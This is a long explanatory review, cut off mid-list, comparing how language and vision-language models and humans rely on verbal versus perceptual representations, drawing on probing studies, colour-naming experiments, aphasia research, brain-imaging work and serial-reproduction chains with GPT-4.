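# Verbal and perceptual representations in language models and in humans

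## What it means to rely on words or on perception

Language models learn mostly from text, though many now accept images too. People learn from sight, hearing, touch and bodily experience, as well as from talk. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers therefore ask whether models rely more than people do on language-like representations, and less on perceptual ones, when remembering, comparing or judging things.

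Two observers can remember the same seven-by-seven grid of alternating red and white tiles differently. One may store it as "a checkerboard", and the other may store the arrangement itself. Both can redraw the board, except that the word doesn't specify which colour goes in the corner. If a single tile near the edge is flipped, an observer who stored only the word will redraw the board without the flaw, while one who stored the arrangement may reproduce it. The difference between the observers is larger when the colours are random, because 49 tiles in two colours can form about 560 trillion boards (2⁴⁹), and English has short names for very few of them.

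In *Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction*, Kumar, Marjieh and colleagues (2024) passed boards of this kind along chains of people and chains of calls to OpenAI's model GPT-4. In some chains each participant copied the previous board, while in others every second step was a written description. The checkerboard seemed to be among the most frequent boards only in the chains with descriptions, for both people and GPT-4.

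A verbal representation is an internal state organised like language, so words or descriptions can express the distinctions it makes. A perceptual representation keeps sensory detail such as shape, hue or pitch, whether or not words exist for it. A system can have both, and it relies on a representation when that representation drives its response. It is harder to establish which representation drives a response than which ones are present.

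### Absence, form and use

The claim that models rely on words can mean that they lack perceptual information, that they store it in a language-like form, or that they have it but do not use it. Each interpretation requires different evidence.

To test whether a detail is missing from a model's internal states, researchers try to recover it with a probe, which reads those states directly instead of relying on the model's answer. If the probe recovers the angle of a line, the states contained the angle. A failed probe is much weaker evidence that the angle was missing, because another probe, or the same one trained on more examples, might have succeeded.

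Testing the claim about form requires pairs of stimuli that people would describe in the same words. For example, people might describe two different irregular boards as "random red tiles, mostly on the left". If a model's internal states for the two boards are practically identical, a verbal format is more likely. If the states differ in ways that match the differences between the tile layouts, they retain detail that the description leaves out.

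Researchers can test whether a model uses the information it holds by comparing what a probe can read from the model with what the model answers. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) showed models a short slanted line and, at the far edge of the picture, a column of eleven dots, and asked which dot the line would hit if extended. The correct answer is the top dot. In the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a probe on the part that processes images recovered the line's angle to within about 2.2 degrees on average and the target dot to within 0.7 of a dot. The model's own answers were off by 4.2 dots when it counted from the top and by 5.6 when it counted from the bottom.

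This is good evidence that the model holds the correct angle, but poor evidence that it is more verbal than a person, because people make the same mistake. Only 6 of the 131 human participants picked the top dot, and the average answer was between the fourth and fifth dots. Researchers do not know whether the human visual system also holds the correct angle at some early stage, and they cannot check it in the same way. Pavlick (2023) points out in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* that researchers can inspect a model's internal processing more precisely than a person's. There is therefore usually no human measurement to compare with the gap between a model's probe result and its answer.

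A model can also lack some perceptual information and fail to use the rest. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) describe tests of audio models on recordings in which the voice contradicts the words, such as a young adult saying "I am an elderly adult". Encoders built for speech recognition suppress pitch, volume and speaker identity in their deeper layers, so some information about the voice never reaches the language model. Probes can recover some of the information that does reach it, but the model still answers according to the words.

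### How the models handle images

A text-only model is trained without images or sound. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar tokens. Successive layers of the network revise these lists, and the last layer assigns a probability to every possible next token. Everything such a model learns about how a lemon looks comes from text about lemons, so it cannot learn details that no text states or implies.

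A vision-language model turns an image into tokens and processes them with a language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the usual three parts: a vision encoder, a small network called a merger, and the language model. The AllSpark Team's *ResVision* (2026) describes how a later model of the same family, Qwen3.8, processes an image. The encoder cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and computes a list of numbers for each, taking the surrounding patches into account. The merger then combines each two-by-two group of patches into one token. Each token therefore represents a region of 32 by 32 pixels, which contains 3,072 colour values, with 2,048 numbers.

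The measured loss of fine pattern is much larger than the small loss those counts would require. The AllSpark Team fitted linear decoders to rebuild the region from its token. The decoders recovered at least half of the variation only for patterns whose repeats are at least about 42 pixels apart. The team also compared fine stripes with the same stripes shifted by half a cycle, which swaps light and dark. On a scale from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite directions), the sets of numbers for the two patterns were 1.42 apart after the first stage and 0.07 apart in the final tokens.

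In one of the AllSpark Team's examples, a model counted three stripes on a shoe that has four, but counted correctly once the photograph was enlarged four times. The mistake came from a loss of resolution, which does not make a model verbal, since a short-sighted person also misses fine stripes.

Other designs compress images at the same point. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 averages 4,096 patch representations down to 256 tokens per image. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) reports that 40 to 60% of the nearest-neighbour rankings among images change after the connecting network projects them into the language model's space. Qwen3-VL's designers tried to limit the damage by also sending features from three levels of the encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model.

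The order of training may matter too. Qwen3-VL's developers first trained only the merger, largely on captioned images, and kept the encoder and the language model frozen. They then trained all the parts together. The connection therefore begins as a way of making images usable by a network that already handles text. But a space of 2,048 dimensions has room for many distinctions that no word expresses, so this training does not necessarily turn images into text.

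A language model can fail to use visual detail that survives the merger. The AllSpark Team placed 6 to 20 small shapes in a strip covered by ten tokens. A simple classifier identified the number of shapes from those ten tokens without error. The language model counted correctly 93 to 100% of the time when there were fewer shapes than tokens, 27% when the numbers were equal, and never when there were more shapes than tokens. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) found that models often answered at chance level on six tasks that depend on vision. Yet when the researchers probed the visual representations at every layer, accuracy stayed close to that of the vision encoder alone.

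Some models generate images as well as read them. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a design in which an encoder converts an image of 256 by 256 pixels into 256 lists of numbers and replaces each list with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. The entry numbers join the words in the model's vocabulary, one network predicts both, and a decoder turns predicted entries back into pixels. With a codebook of 16,384 entries, the code for an image takes up 448 bytes, about 440 times less than the raw pixels, so a good deal of detail is lost. Other designs pair the language model with a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise step by step. *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes attempts to generate pixels directly, without a fixed compressor.

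Codebook entries are discrete, as words are, so Li and colleagues speak of a "visual language", but an entry need not correspond to anything nameable. Discrete codes seem to do about as well as continuous ones on ordinary tests. In *G-STAR* (2026), discrete codes averaged 64.7 across image-understanding benchmarks and continuous ones 64.6. Li and colleagues also trained one tokenizer with and without an added objective that ties image codes to their captions. Tying the codes to language made them easier to model jointly with text but made the reconstructed pictures worse (a standard error measure rose from 1.86 to 2.23).

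### Embeddings, probes and tables of distances

An embedding can represent a whole sentence or image as well as a token. Kumar and colleagues, for instance, converted each description of a board into 768 numbers. They used a network trained to place texts with similar meanings close together and other texts farther apart, so two descriptions of stripes lie near each other even if they share few words.

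A typical probe is a linear formula fitted to a model's internal states for which the researcher knows the right answer, then tested on new states. The probe may learn the task itself from superficial regularities in the input. To guard against this, Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A failure of Imagination*, fit the same probes to a network with random, untrained weights. If a probe does well on the trained model and badly on the random one, it must be using something that training added to the internal states.

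Representational similarity analysis compares two systems, without fitting a probe, by correlating their tables of distances between the same items. Suppose a person rates, from 0 to 10, how different a lemon, a tennis ball and a strawberry look from one another. A researcher then computes the distances between a model's embeddings of the same three things, puts them on the same scale, and correlates them with the person's ratings.

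| Pair | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| lemon, tennis ball | 1 | 7 |
| lemon, strawberry | 6 | 2 |
| tennis ball, strawberry | 8 | 9 |

The person's average distance is 5 and the model's is 6. Subtracting the averages leaves −4, 1, 3 for the person and 1, −4, 3 for the model. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives −4 − 4 + 9 = 1. The squares of each set add up to 26, so the correlation is 1/26, or about 0.04. The two arrangements, or representational geometries, have almost nothing in common because the person put the yellow things together and the model put the fruit together. A model with distances of 2, 7 and 9 would have correlated perfectly with the person, even though each distance is one higher, because correlation depends on the pattern of the distances and not on their overall size.

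Real studies need far more items (a hundred items give 4,950 pairs). If the person had rated what kind of thing each item is, their table might have resembled the model's, so a low correlation can result from the question asked rather than from how the person or the model represents the items. A high correlation does not establish whether a representation is verbal or perceptual, since a text-only model could learn to place lemons near tennis balls from written statements that both are yellow.

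### Older arguments about format

The psychologist Allan Paivio developed dual coding theory from the 1960s onwards. It holds that people have separate but linked systems for words and images. People can store a word like "lemon" in both systems, which would explain why they remember concrete words better than abstract ones. On this view, a person who remembers the checkerboard has probably stored both its name and an image of it.

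Stephen Kosslyn and Zenon Pylyshyn disagreed about the second of these. Kosslyn held that mental images are picture-like and preserve spatial layout. Pylyshyn held that the underlying representation is propositional, meaning a structured description, and that the experience of seeing a picture in the mind is not evidence against this. In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) write that opinion has largely settled on the view that most people's mental images are picture-like. They add that the 1 to 4% of people who report no mental imagery complicate this view, because they do almost as well as others on tasks thought to require imagery.

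McCarty and Morales gave such a task to 100 people and a range of models. In one item, a capital D is turned 90 degrees to the left and a J is attached at the bottom centre, which makes an umbrella. Over 60 items, graded from 1 to 5, people averaged 2.85, GPT-5 3.35 and Gemini 3 Pro 3.65. OpenAI's o3 did worse when it had to generate a picture at each step (2.77, against 3.13 without). McCarty and Morales take this as a sign that language alone may be enough. That inference is open to doubt, because the companies do not publish the designs of these models, which could solve the task using a representation of spatial relations that is neither a sentence nor a picture. The scores do undermine the assumption that success at an imagery task requires pictures.

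The symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad posed in 1990, mostly concerns systems that lack perception. Xie and Alanwar summarise it by comparing a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols to someone learning Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. In *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, Friedrich, Fischer and Raab (2025) argue that a language model may state that an apple is red, but only because "apple" often occurs near "red", whereas a person has experienced the colour. Pavlick and others reply that the relations among words may carry the essential parts of meaning. The grounding argument is weaker against a vision-language model, because its input includes red pixels. The argument also does not show that people rely only on perception. According to Friedrich and colleagues, the most widely accepted view today is a hybrid one, in which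 concepts are partly grounded in experience and partly represented in a format not tied to any sense. Any contrast between people and models is therefore likely to be one of degree.

### What an answer in words leaves open

A vision-language model answers in text regardless of how it reached the answer, and people often do the same. Someone who looks at two greens and says "the left one is darker" has used words to report the comparison but probably not to make it. Text can also carry more detail than an ordinary description would. When GPT-4 had to copy a board in the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, it typed a grid of 0s and 1s, which can preserve every tile.

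Training experiments that examine models' internal states support the same point. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught some models invented names for unfamiliar shapes and trained others directly on matching the shapes. Both kinds answered by choosing among lettered options. The directly trained models matched shapes better, although their internal states translated less readily into distinct words. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that these models had learned to compare the shapes visually. Their method for translating states into words misses some content, so it does not strictly rule out a verbal route, but the answers alone could not have distinguished the two kinds of model.

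Pavlick proposes testing for causes by changing one part of a model's internal state and checking whether the response changes too. Without such a test, the information a probe finds might be a by-product that influences nothing. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* reports interventions of this kind, in which shifting a model's state along a direction that represents a colour makes the model report a red flower as blue. This shows that the model uses the direction, but not whether the representation is verbal or perceptual, because blue has a name and either kind would have produced the word.

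## How far people rely on words

In colour experiments, a person comparing two shades of blue may judge them by eye, by name or by both, and psychologists have spent decades trying to separate these methods. People who silently name what they see will tend to resemble a text-only model, so how much the human group does this affects how verbal any model appears by comparison.

### Two words for blue

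Russian has no single word for all blues, so speakers call lighter blues *goluboy* and darker ones *siniy*. Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, tested whether this distinction affects a comparison that does not require words. They showed people three blue squares at once and asked which of the two lower squares was identical to the upper one. The squares stayed on the screen until the person answered, so the task required little memory. The colors of the two lower squares had the same Russian name in some trials and different names in others.

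Each person also did the task while silently rehearsing a string of digits, which occupies language, and while holding a spatial pattern in memory, which does not. Psychologists call the digit task verbal interference. The 21 Russian speakers in the analysis had the following average times for pairs of similar blues.

| Second task | Different names | Same name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 ms | 1,288 ms |
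| Spatial pattern | 1,162 ms | 1,270 ms |
| Digits | 1,325 ms | 1,260 ms |

With no second task, the Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster when the blues had different names. They kept this advantage during the spatial task but lost it while rehearsing digits. The names made no difference when the blues were easy to tell apart. The 21 English speakers had no such advantage in any condition. When asked to sort the squares, though, they put the border between "light blue" and "dark blue" in almost exactly the same place as the Russian speakers put theirs. They could evidently draw the distinction, but they did not seem to use it when matching squares.

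A language could produce such an advantage in two ways, and *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* explains how verbal interference distinguishes them. Years of telling *siniy* from *goluboy* might train the visual system itself, in which case the advantage should persist whatever else the person is doing. Or the words might be active during the comparison, in which case a second task that uses language should remove the advantage. The digit result favours the second explanation, but it does not imply a deliberate strategy, because names can come to mind without any decision to use them.

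Later experiments cast doubt on the finding. *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination* (Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes, 2020) repeated the condition that had no second task, with 17 Russian speakers and 18 controls, using 15 of the original 20 blues and more trials per pair. It found no speed advantage at the border between the two Russian blues. In a second experiment, Russian speakers had an advantage at the border between light blue and green, so the method could detect one.

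Martinovic and colleagues suggest another explanation for the 2007 result. The original experiment had only four trials per pair of colours and averaged over the pairs. Dark blues are hard to tell apart on a light background, and the Russian speakers were slower overall than the English speakers. If the Russian speakers were especially slow on dark pairs, which share a name, their average response time for same-name pairs would rise, and they would seem to have an advantage in telling apart colours with different names.

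A general difficulty with dark blues does not easily explain the effect of rehearsing digits, because the difficulty should have remained during rehearsal. In the original data, rehearsing digits slowed responses to differently named pairs by 161 milliseconds, while responses to same-name pairs became 28 milliseconds faster. However, in the condition where the Russian speakers in 2007 were faster on differently named pairs, they were also less accurate on them (87%, against 93%). Winawer and colleagues argue that trading accuracy for speed does not explain their results. The replication also has a weakness, because most of its Russian speakers were multilingual students from the Baltic states, and 7 of the 18 controls had a first language other than English.

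*Linguistic encoding and blue shade discrimination* (Vanek, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) also found no effect in a much larger test. In it, 3,912 people with 80 native languages chose which of two blue tiles completed a three-by-three grid. Speakers of the 16 languages with two words for blue did not differ significantly from the rest in speed or accuracy. Completing a grid differs slightly from matching a square, but an effect that held across languages should probably have appeared in a sample that large.

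Some evidence from the brain points the other way. Greek also has two words for blue, and *Language and Color Perception* describes recordings in which the two blues produced a larger visual mismatch negativity, a brain response to unexpected changes, in Greek speakers than in English speakers. This difference could come from words active during the recordings or from long training.

Language has a stronger influence when people must remember a colour. In experiments that *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* reviews, people briefly saw a colour and then had to pick it out from a pair. English speakers did better when one colour of the pair was green and the other blue. Speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea with different colour categories, did better when the two colours fell in different Berinmo categories, but not when they fell in different English ones.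 The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Winawer and colleagues quote, objects that such results show only that people remember a colour both as an image and as a label. This is a fair objection to the idea that language changes what people see, but people whose memory improves because of a label are still relying on a verbal representation, which is the relevant point for a comparison with models.

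### Describing a face and learning a category

Describing something in words can also make memory of it worse. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Some then described the robber's face in writing, while others did an unrelated task. Those who wrote a description were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick the robber out of a line-up, an effect known as verbal overshadowing.

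In 2014 Alogna and colleagues published replications, by many laboratories, of an experiment testing whether describing a face seen in a video makes people worse at picking it out of a line-up. When people described the face straight after the video and saw the line-up 20 minutes later, the description lowered correct choices by 4 percentage points. When they waited 20 minutes and described the face just before the line-up, the drop was 16 points. Xie and Alanwar treat the effect as evidence that words compress visual information and lose some of it. The timing makes it less likely that the description simply overwrites the image, since an early description should then do as much damage as a late one. Describing a face might instead lead people to check one feature at a time for a while, which is a poor way to recognise a face. It might also make them more reluctant to choose anyone, which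 would lower the score without changing how they remember the face.

The evidence that words help is clearer for learning. In *Finding categories through words* (2020), Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan had people sort coloured or shaped items into two unfamiliar groups and learn the rule from feedback. The rule had the same structure for everyone, but some people saw features that are easy to name in English and others saw features that are hard to name. Across seven experiments, people learned faster and more accurately when the features were easy to name.

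Zettersten and Lupyan explain this by how people test guesses. A learner who suspects that "the red ones" belong together can keep that guess in mind and check it on the next trial, but a learner who suspects the same of a brownish, purplish grey has to remember either the shade or a long description. The main alternative explanation is that nameable colours are also easier to tell apart, so the experiment needs sets of colours that are equally distinguishable. Nameability, meaning how readily people agree on a short name for something, also affects vision-language models, so finding that it affects people does not by itself show a difference between people and these models.

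### Reasoning after the loss of language

People seem able to do some kinds of reasoning without words. Brain damage sometimes causes aphasia, a loss of the ability to produce or understand language, and Xie and Alanwar cite studies in which people with severe aphasia could still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about other people's minds.

Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) extended this to logic in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning ...*. They tested two people, S.A. and G.S., with extensive damage to the language areas of the left hemisphere. Both scored at or near chance on tests of grammar. For example, they could not reliably work out who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin".

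In one task, S.A. and G.S. had to find the hidden rule that turned one list of digits into another, such as 5 7 into 7 5 7. They tested their guesses on further lists. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, and neither differed significantly from people without aphasia. They also completed patterns of geometric shapes. S.A. solved 25 of 30 problems and G.S. solved 26, which were 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages.

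Kean and colleagues also scanned healthy adults with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In the brain's language areas, the signal was 1.55% higher when people read sentences than when they read lists of made-up words. It was only 0.26% higher when they had to find a rule than when they applied a known one, and it was no higher for harder logical arguments than for easier ones. Both the harder and easier arguments activated the language areas strongly because people had to read them. Reading a problem and solving it therefore seem to involve different parts of the brain.

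Two patients is a small sample, but aphasia this severe is rare, and people with milder aphasia might be using the language they have left. The more important limit is that someone who can reason without words after brain damage might still use words if they were available. Kean and colleagues accept that words may help healthy people store intermediate results, as written digits or diagrams do. They also do not claim that children can learn to reason without words.

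Reasoning without words does not have to be perceptual. It may use something like a mental diagram, or abstract symbols that combine according to rules, and the experiments do not show which. The second possibility makes comparisons with language models particularly difficult, because a system of symbols can have parts and rules for combining them, as a language does, without containing any English or Russian words.

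### Inner speech and mental images

People also differ in how often they experience thinking in words. In 2008 Christopher Heavey and Russell Hurlburt gave 30 students beepers that sounded at random times and asked them to note what was in their minds just before each beep. The students reported inner speech in about a quarter of the samples and mental images in about a third. These rates varied widely from student to student.

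In *Not everybody has an inner voice* (2024), Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. The first group did worse at remembering words and judging rhymes, but the two groups did not differ in how quickly they switched between tasks or how strongly categories affected their perceptual judgments. This lack of difference may mean that people use names without hearing an inner voice, or that the tests of switching and perception did not depend on names in either group. Either way, how much people say they talk to themselves is not a reliable measure of how much they used words in a particular task.

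Reports of imagery have similar limits. FORRT's *Studies published in the 2020s*, part of a register of replications, lists a study by Azañón and colleagues (2025) in which the vividness of people's imagery did not predict how much perception interfered with it. People without mental images who still do well at imagery tasks might be using words, or spatial information that they don't experience as a picture, and questionnaires about vividness cannot show which.

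### Why captions predict the visual cortex

Researchers can also look for language in the visual system. The ventral visual cortex, towards the underside of the back of the brain, contains regions that respond most to faces, bodies or places. A text-only model given a caption of a photograph can predict the activity of these regions in a person looking at the photograph, even if the person never sees the caption.

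In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception ...*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (July 2026) examined which captions and models best predict brain responses to photographs. They used fMRI recordings from eight people who had viewed the same 906 photographs during a memory task. Each photograph had one caption by an online worker and one from each of five vision-language models. They turned every caption into embeddings with five text-only models and fitted linear formulas to predict the response at each small point of the cortex from those embeddings, then tested the formulas on photographs left out of the fitting.

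In brain regions that respond to bodies, the correlation between predicted and measured activity was about 0.34 with the human captions and 0.37 with the best machine captions. In regions that respond to places, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.36. Features from networks that had processed the photographs did only slightly better. These correlations include scanner noise, so the unexplained activity doesn't measure what words leave out.

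Several things made captions better predictors:

- **Detail.** The most predictive captions averaged 28 to 37 words, against 11 for the human ones, and contained more adjectives and visual words.
- **Fluency.** Short captions by the model Phi-4 slightly outperformed human captions of the same length. A language model found their wording much more predictable, which Bavaresco and colleagues take as a sign of fluency.
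- **The model that reads the caption.** Models trained to represent the meaning of whole texts consistently did better than models trained only to predict the next word.
- **The layer.** Predictions were best in the middle-to-late layers, shortly after a stage that earlier research associates with abstract grammar and meaning.

Machine captions may predict brain activity better than human ones partly because some human captions are careless. When Bavaresco and colleagues averaged the embeddings of five human captions for each photograph, the averages predicted brain activity about as well as a single machine caption did. Machine captions also carry some visual knowledge, because a vision-language model has to process a photograph to describe it.

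A formula could predict activity in high-level visual regions from captions even if high-level vision were not verbal at all. Suppose a region responds strongly to the visual arrangement of two eyes, a nose and a mouth. Captions of photographs that show this arrangement will tend to contain words such as "woman" or "boy", so a formula can learn to predict the response from those words. The photograph causes both the words and the activity, so the region need not have access to the words.

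Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models ...*, cite research in which language-only models predicted activity in the visual cortex of macaques about as well as vision models did. Macaques do not think in English, so predicting a brain area's activity from English text is not enough to show that the area uses words.

For a second measure in the July study, Bavaresco and colleagues compared tables of distances to test whether photographs that produce similar activity also have similar captions. Captions and visual features each accounted for less than half of the explainable variation. When people arranged photographs by similarity, some captions matched their arrangements better than any of the visual features did. This would be expected if people arrange photographs by their contents, which captions state directly.

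### Damage between language and vision

To find out whether language influences the visual cortex, researchers need to change the contribution of language and measure how the visual response changes. Chen and colleagues came closer to this by studying people who had had strokes. They first compared three neural networks that shared a basic design but were trained differently. MoCo learned from images alone, ResNet learned to assign one-word labels to images, and CLIP learned to match images with captions.

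Researchers compared each network's table of distances between objects with the corresponding table from the ventral visual cortex. They then removed whatever MoCo and ResNet could predict and checked whether CLIP predicted anything further. It did in all four sets of recordings. In two sets, people named pictures, aloud or in Chinese Sign Language, and in a third they judged from grey pictures whether a fruit or vegetable is normally red. In these three sets, the extra match with CLIP was stronger in the left hemisphere, where most people process language. In the fourth, three people only had to watch for artificial pictures among ordinary ones. The extra match was also present there, but it was not stronger in the left hemisphere.

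CLIP had also seen more images, and more varied ones, than the other networks, which could explain its better match. When Chen and colleagues compared a smaller CLIP with an image-only network trained on the same images, the extra match disappeared in both sets where people named pictures but remained in the other two. The smaller CLIP was much worse at recognising objects, so this comparison may underestimate the effect of captions. Still, if silent or spoken naming had produced the extra match, it should have been most robust in the sets where people named pictures.

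The test with stroke patients is more informative. Thirty-three patients did the fruit-and-vegetable task in the scanner. Their ventral visual cortex was intact, but their strokes had damaged the nerve fibres linking it to language areas to different degrees. Chen and colleagues estimated how intact those fibres were from how water diffused along them.

The more intact a patient's fibres between the visual cortex and the left angular gyrus, an area that helps to combine meanings, the better their brain activity matched CLIP (a correlation of 0.41) and the worse it matched MoCo (−0.51). Fibres to the right angular gyrus showed no such relation. When the networks were trained on identical images, the correlation with CLIP was weaker (0.34). Chen and colleagues conclude that language influences activity in the visual cortex while people look at things.

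This is better evidence than a caption's ability to predict brain activity, because it links the match to a physical connection between language and vision. But it is still a correlation across patients, who differ in many ways besides these fibres. When Chen and colleagues tested six language areas separately, only the angular gyrus gave a significant result (p = 0.020), which would not survive a standard correction for six tests (0.05/6, or about 0.008). The weaker match could also have developed after the stroke, if the visual cortex gradually reorganised itself once it was cut off from language. It would then be little evidence about moment-to-moment vision in healthy people.

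The patients were also almost as accurate as healthy people at the task (90%, against 92%), so a change in how the visual cortex represents a tomato did not noticeably affect whether people could say that tomatoes are red. The task was deliberately easy, though, and a harder one might have revealed a difference. Probes of language models have a similar limit, because they can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it.

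### Measuring silent naming

People use words in some tasks and not others, so a study that compares them with a model needs to measure how much its human participants were silently naming. The most direct method is verbal interference, because people who rely on names should do worse when a second task also requires language. In the Russian experiment, participants showed a 124-millisecond advantage without the digit task and a 64-millisecond disadvantage with it. The difference, about 190 milliseconds, is an estimate of how much names contributed.

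Kean and colleagues argue that the verbal task and the non-verbal control in such a test must be equally hard, and that the verbal task must disrupt the main task reliably more than the control does. The control should also disrupt some other task, to show that it is strong enough to interfere at all. Winawer and colleagues met the second condition, but the English speakers were also slowest while rehearsing digits, so the digits may have been harder than the spatial pattern. Kean and colleagues add that many verbal tasks occupy the brain areas for hearing and pronouncing speech, which are different from those for words and grammar. Repeating digits may be one of these tasks, so people could still be relying on words even if repeating digits didn't disrupt their performance.

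In a second method, a separate group names every item before the main experiment. If people remember or match the items with widely agreed names much better than items that are just as easy to tell apart but lack such names, they are probably using names. Researchers can't easily make a model rehearse digits silently, but they can give it the same nameable and unnameable items as the people.

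## Passing pictures along a chain, with and without words

In 1932 the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett described experiments in which one person drew a picture from memory, the next person drew that drawing from memory, and so on. Psychologists call this method serial reproduction. One chain began with an Egyptian hieroglyph that looks like an owl and ended with a cat. Bartlett concluded that people fill gaps in their memory with what their culture has made familiar, and that a chain exaggerates this tendency. One person's errors are small and hard to interpret, but errors that everyone makes in the same direction add up along the chain.

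Kumar and colleagues used chains of this kind to compare people with GPT-4. In vision-only chains, participants passed on only boards, while mixed chains alternated between boards and descriptions. Adding descriptions changed people's boards more than GPT-4's, so Kumar and colleagues infer that GPT-4 was already relying on language when it handled pictures. This inference depends on a mathematical result about where chains end up.

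### Why a chain settles on what its members expect

An observer's prior is what they expect before seeing the stimulus. In *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, Xu and Griffiths (2010) treat remembering as a guess that combines this prior with an imperfect view of the stimulus, and work out what happens in a chain of such guesses.

A world with only two patterns, A and B, is enough to show the result. Suppose that an observer who has a pattern in mind draws it correctly 80% of the time and draws the other one 20% of the time. Anyone who sees a drawing of B then has to allow for the chance that the previous person meant A. If the observers' prior for A is 0.9, Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities that the previous person meant A:

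- after a drawing of A, (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.72 / 0.74, or about 0.97;
- after a drawing of B, (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69.

So A is more likely than B even after a drawing of B. Each observer picks A or B at random with these probabilities and then draws it, with the same 20% chance of a mistake.

Suppose 740 of 1,000 such chains currently show A. Of the 740 observers who see A, 720 settle on A, and so do 180 of the 260 who see B. That makes 900 out of 1,000, which is exactly the prior. When those 900 draw, 720 produce an A, and 20 of the other 100 produce an A by mistake, so 740 chains show A again and the proportions stay the same. If a different number of chains show A at the start, the number moves toward 740. From 500, it rises to about 700, then 733, then 739.

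Xu and Griffiths prove the same thing for stimuli of any kind. A chain alternates between choosing an interpretation given a drawing and choosing a drawing given an interpretation. This procedure is called Gibbs sampling, and it converges to a known distribution. The proof assumes that all members of the chain share a prior, that they choose interpretations in proportion to their probability, and that a chain can eventually get from any drawing to any other. Xu and Griffiths also tested the result by teaching groups of participants what sizes of fish to expect. Participants then saw fish briefly and reproduced their widths. The chains moved towards the sizes each group had learned.

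Noise determines how fast a chain gets there. For a quantity such as the width of a fish, an observer's average reproduction is λ times the width they saw plus (1 − λ) times the width they expected, where

λ = 1 / (1 + noise variance / prior variance).

If the two variances are equal, λ is 0.5, so each step halves the distance to the expected width, and about a thousandth of it remains after ten steps. If the noise variance is a ninth of the prior variance, λ is 0.9, and 35% of the distance remains after ten steps. The more accurate the copiers, the more steps a chain needs to get close to the expected width, and if they copy perfectly, the width never changes, whatever they expect.

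### Adding a step in words

People may use different priors to interpret pictures and descriptions. Someone might expect a picture to contain any arrangement of tiles, but expect a description to be about stripes or squares, because those have names. Kumar and colleagues show that if the visual and verbal priors are identical, adding descriptions to a chain doesn't change its final distribution of boards. So if adding descriptions does change that distribution, the priors differ, under the model's assumptions.

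In the two-pattern world, suppose the visual prior for A is 0.5, the verbal prior is 0.9, and each drawing or description is 80% reliable. In the long run, A appears on half of the boards in the vision-only chain and on about 712 in 1,000 in the mixed chain. When 1,000 people see the mixed chain's boards, about 627 conclude that the pattern is A, and about 576 descriptions are of A because people sometimes describe the wrong pattern. The readers expect A, so about 854 of them conclude that the pattern is A. About 712 of the boards they draw show A, so the proportion stays the same.

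The table gives the share of A at the end of each kind of chain, including chains with less reliable steps. At 50% reliability, the observer draws at random.

| Visual prior for A | Verbal prior for A | Reliability of each step | Vision-only chain | Mixed chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 80% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 60% | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

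When the observer draws at random, the two chains end in the same place even though the priors are as far apart as in the top row. At 60% reliability, most of the difference between the chains has already disappeared. A small difference can therefore mean either that the observer's priors are similar or that the observer is careless.

Noise can also create a difference between the chains. Suppose that observers in both chains have the same prior, 0.9, but that each step is 95% reliable in the mixed chain and 80% reliable in the vision-only chain. The mixed chain then ends at 0.86 and the vision-only chain at 0.74. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of priors only if people and models draw about equally well in both chains.

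### The boards that people and GPT-4 produced

Kumar and colleagues recruited 348 native English speakers online. They ran 100 vision-only chains and 100 mixed chains, each with ten boards of seven by seven tiles, and started both sets from the same random boards. In the vision-only chains, each participant studied a board for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. In the mixed chains, participants who saw a board described it so that a reader could reconstruct it, and participants who saw a description made the board from it. Nobody took part in the same chain twice.

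GPT-4 went through the same number of chains and steps. In its vision-only chains, it received an image of the board and had to print the tiles as accurately as possible as a matrix, with 1 for red and 0 for white. The matrix then became the next image. In the mixed chains, it wrote descriptions following the same instructions as the people, and printed a matrix from each description.

Kumar and colleagues compared the boards by how complex they were, on the reasoning that an observer who abstracts will simplify. They used three measures:

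- Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that would print the board. No method can compute it exactly, so they estimated it by cutting the board into four-by-four blocks whose complexity has a known value.
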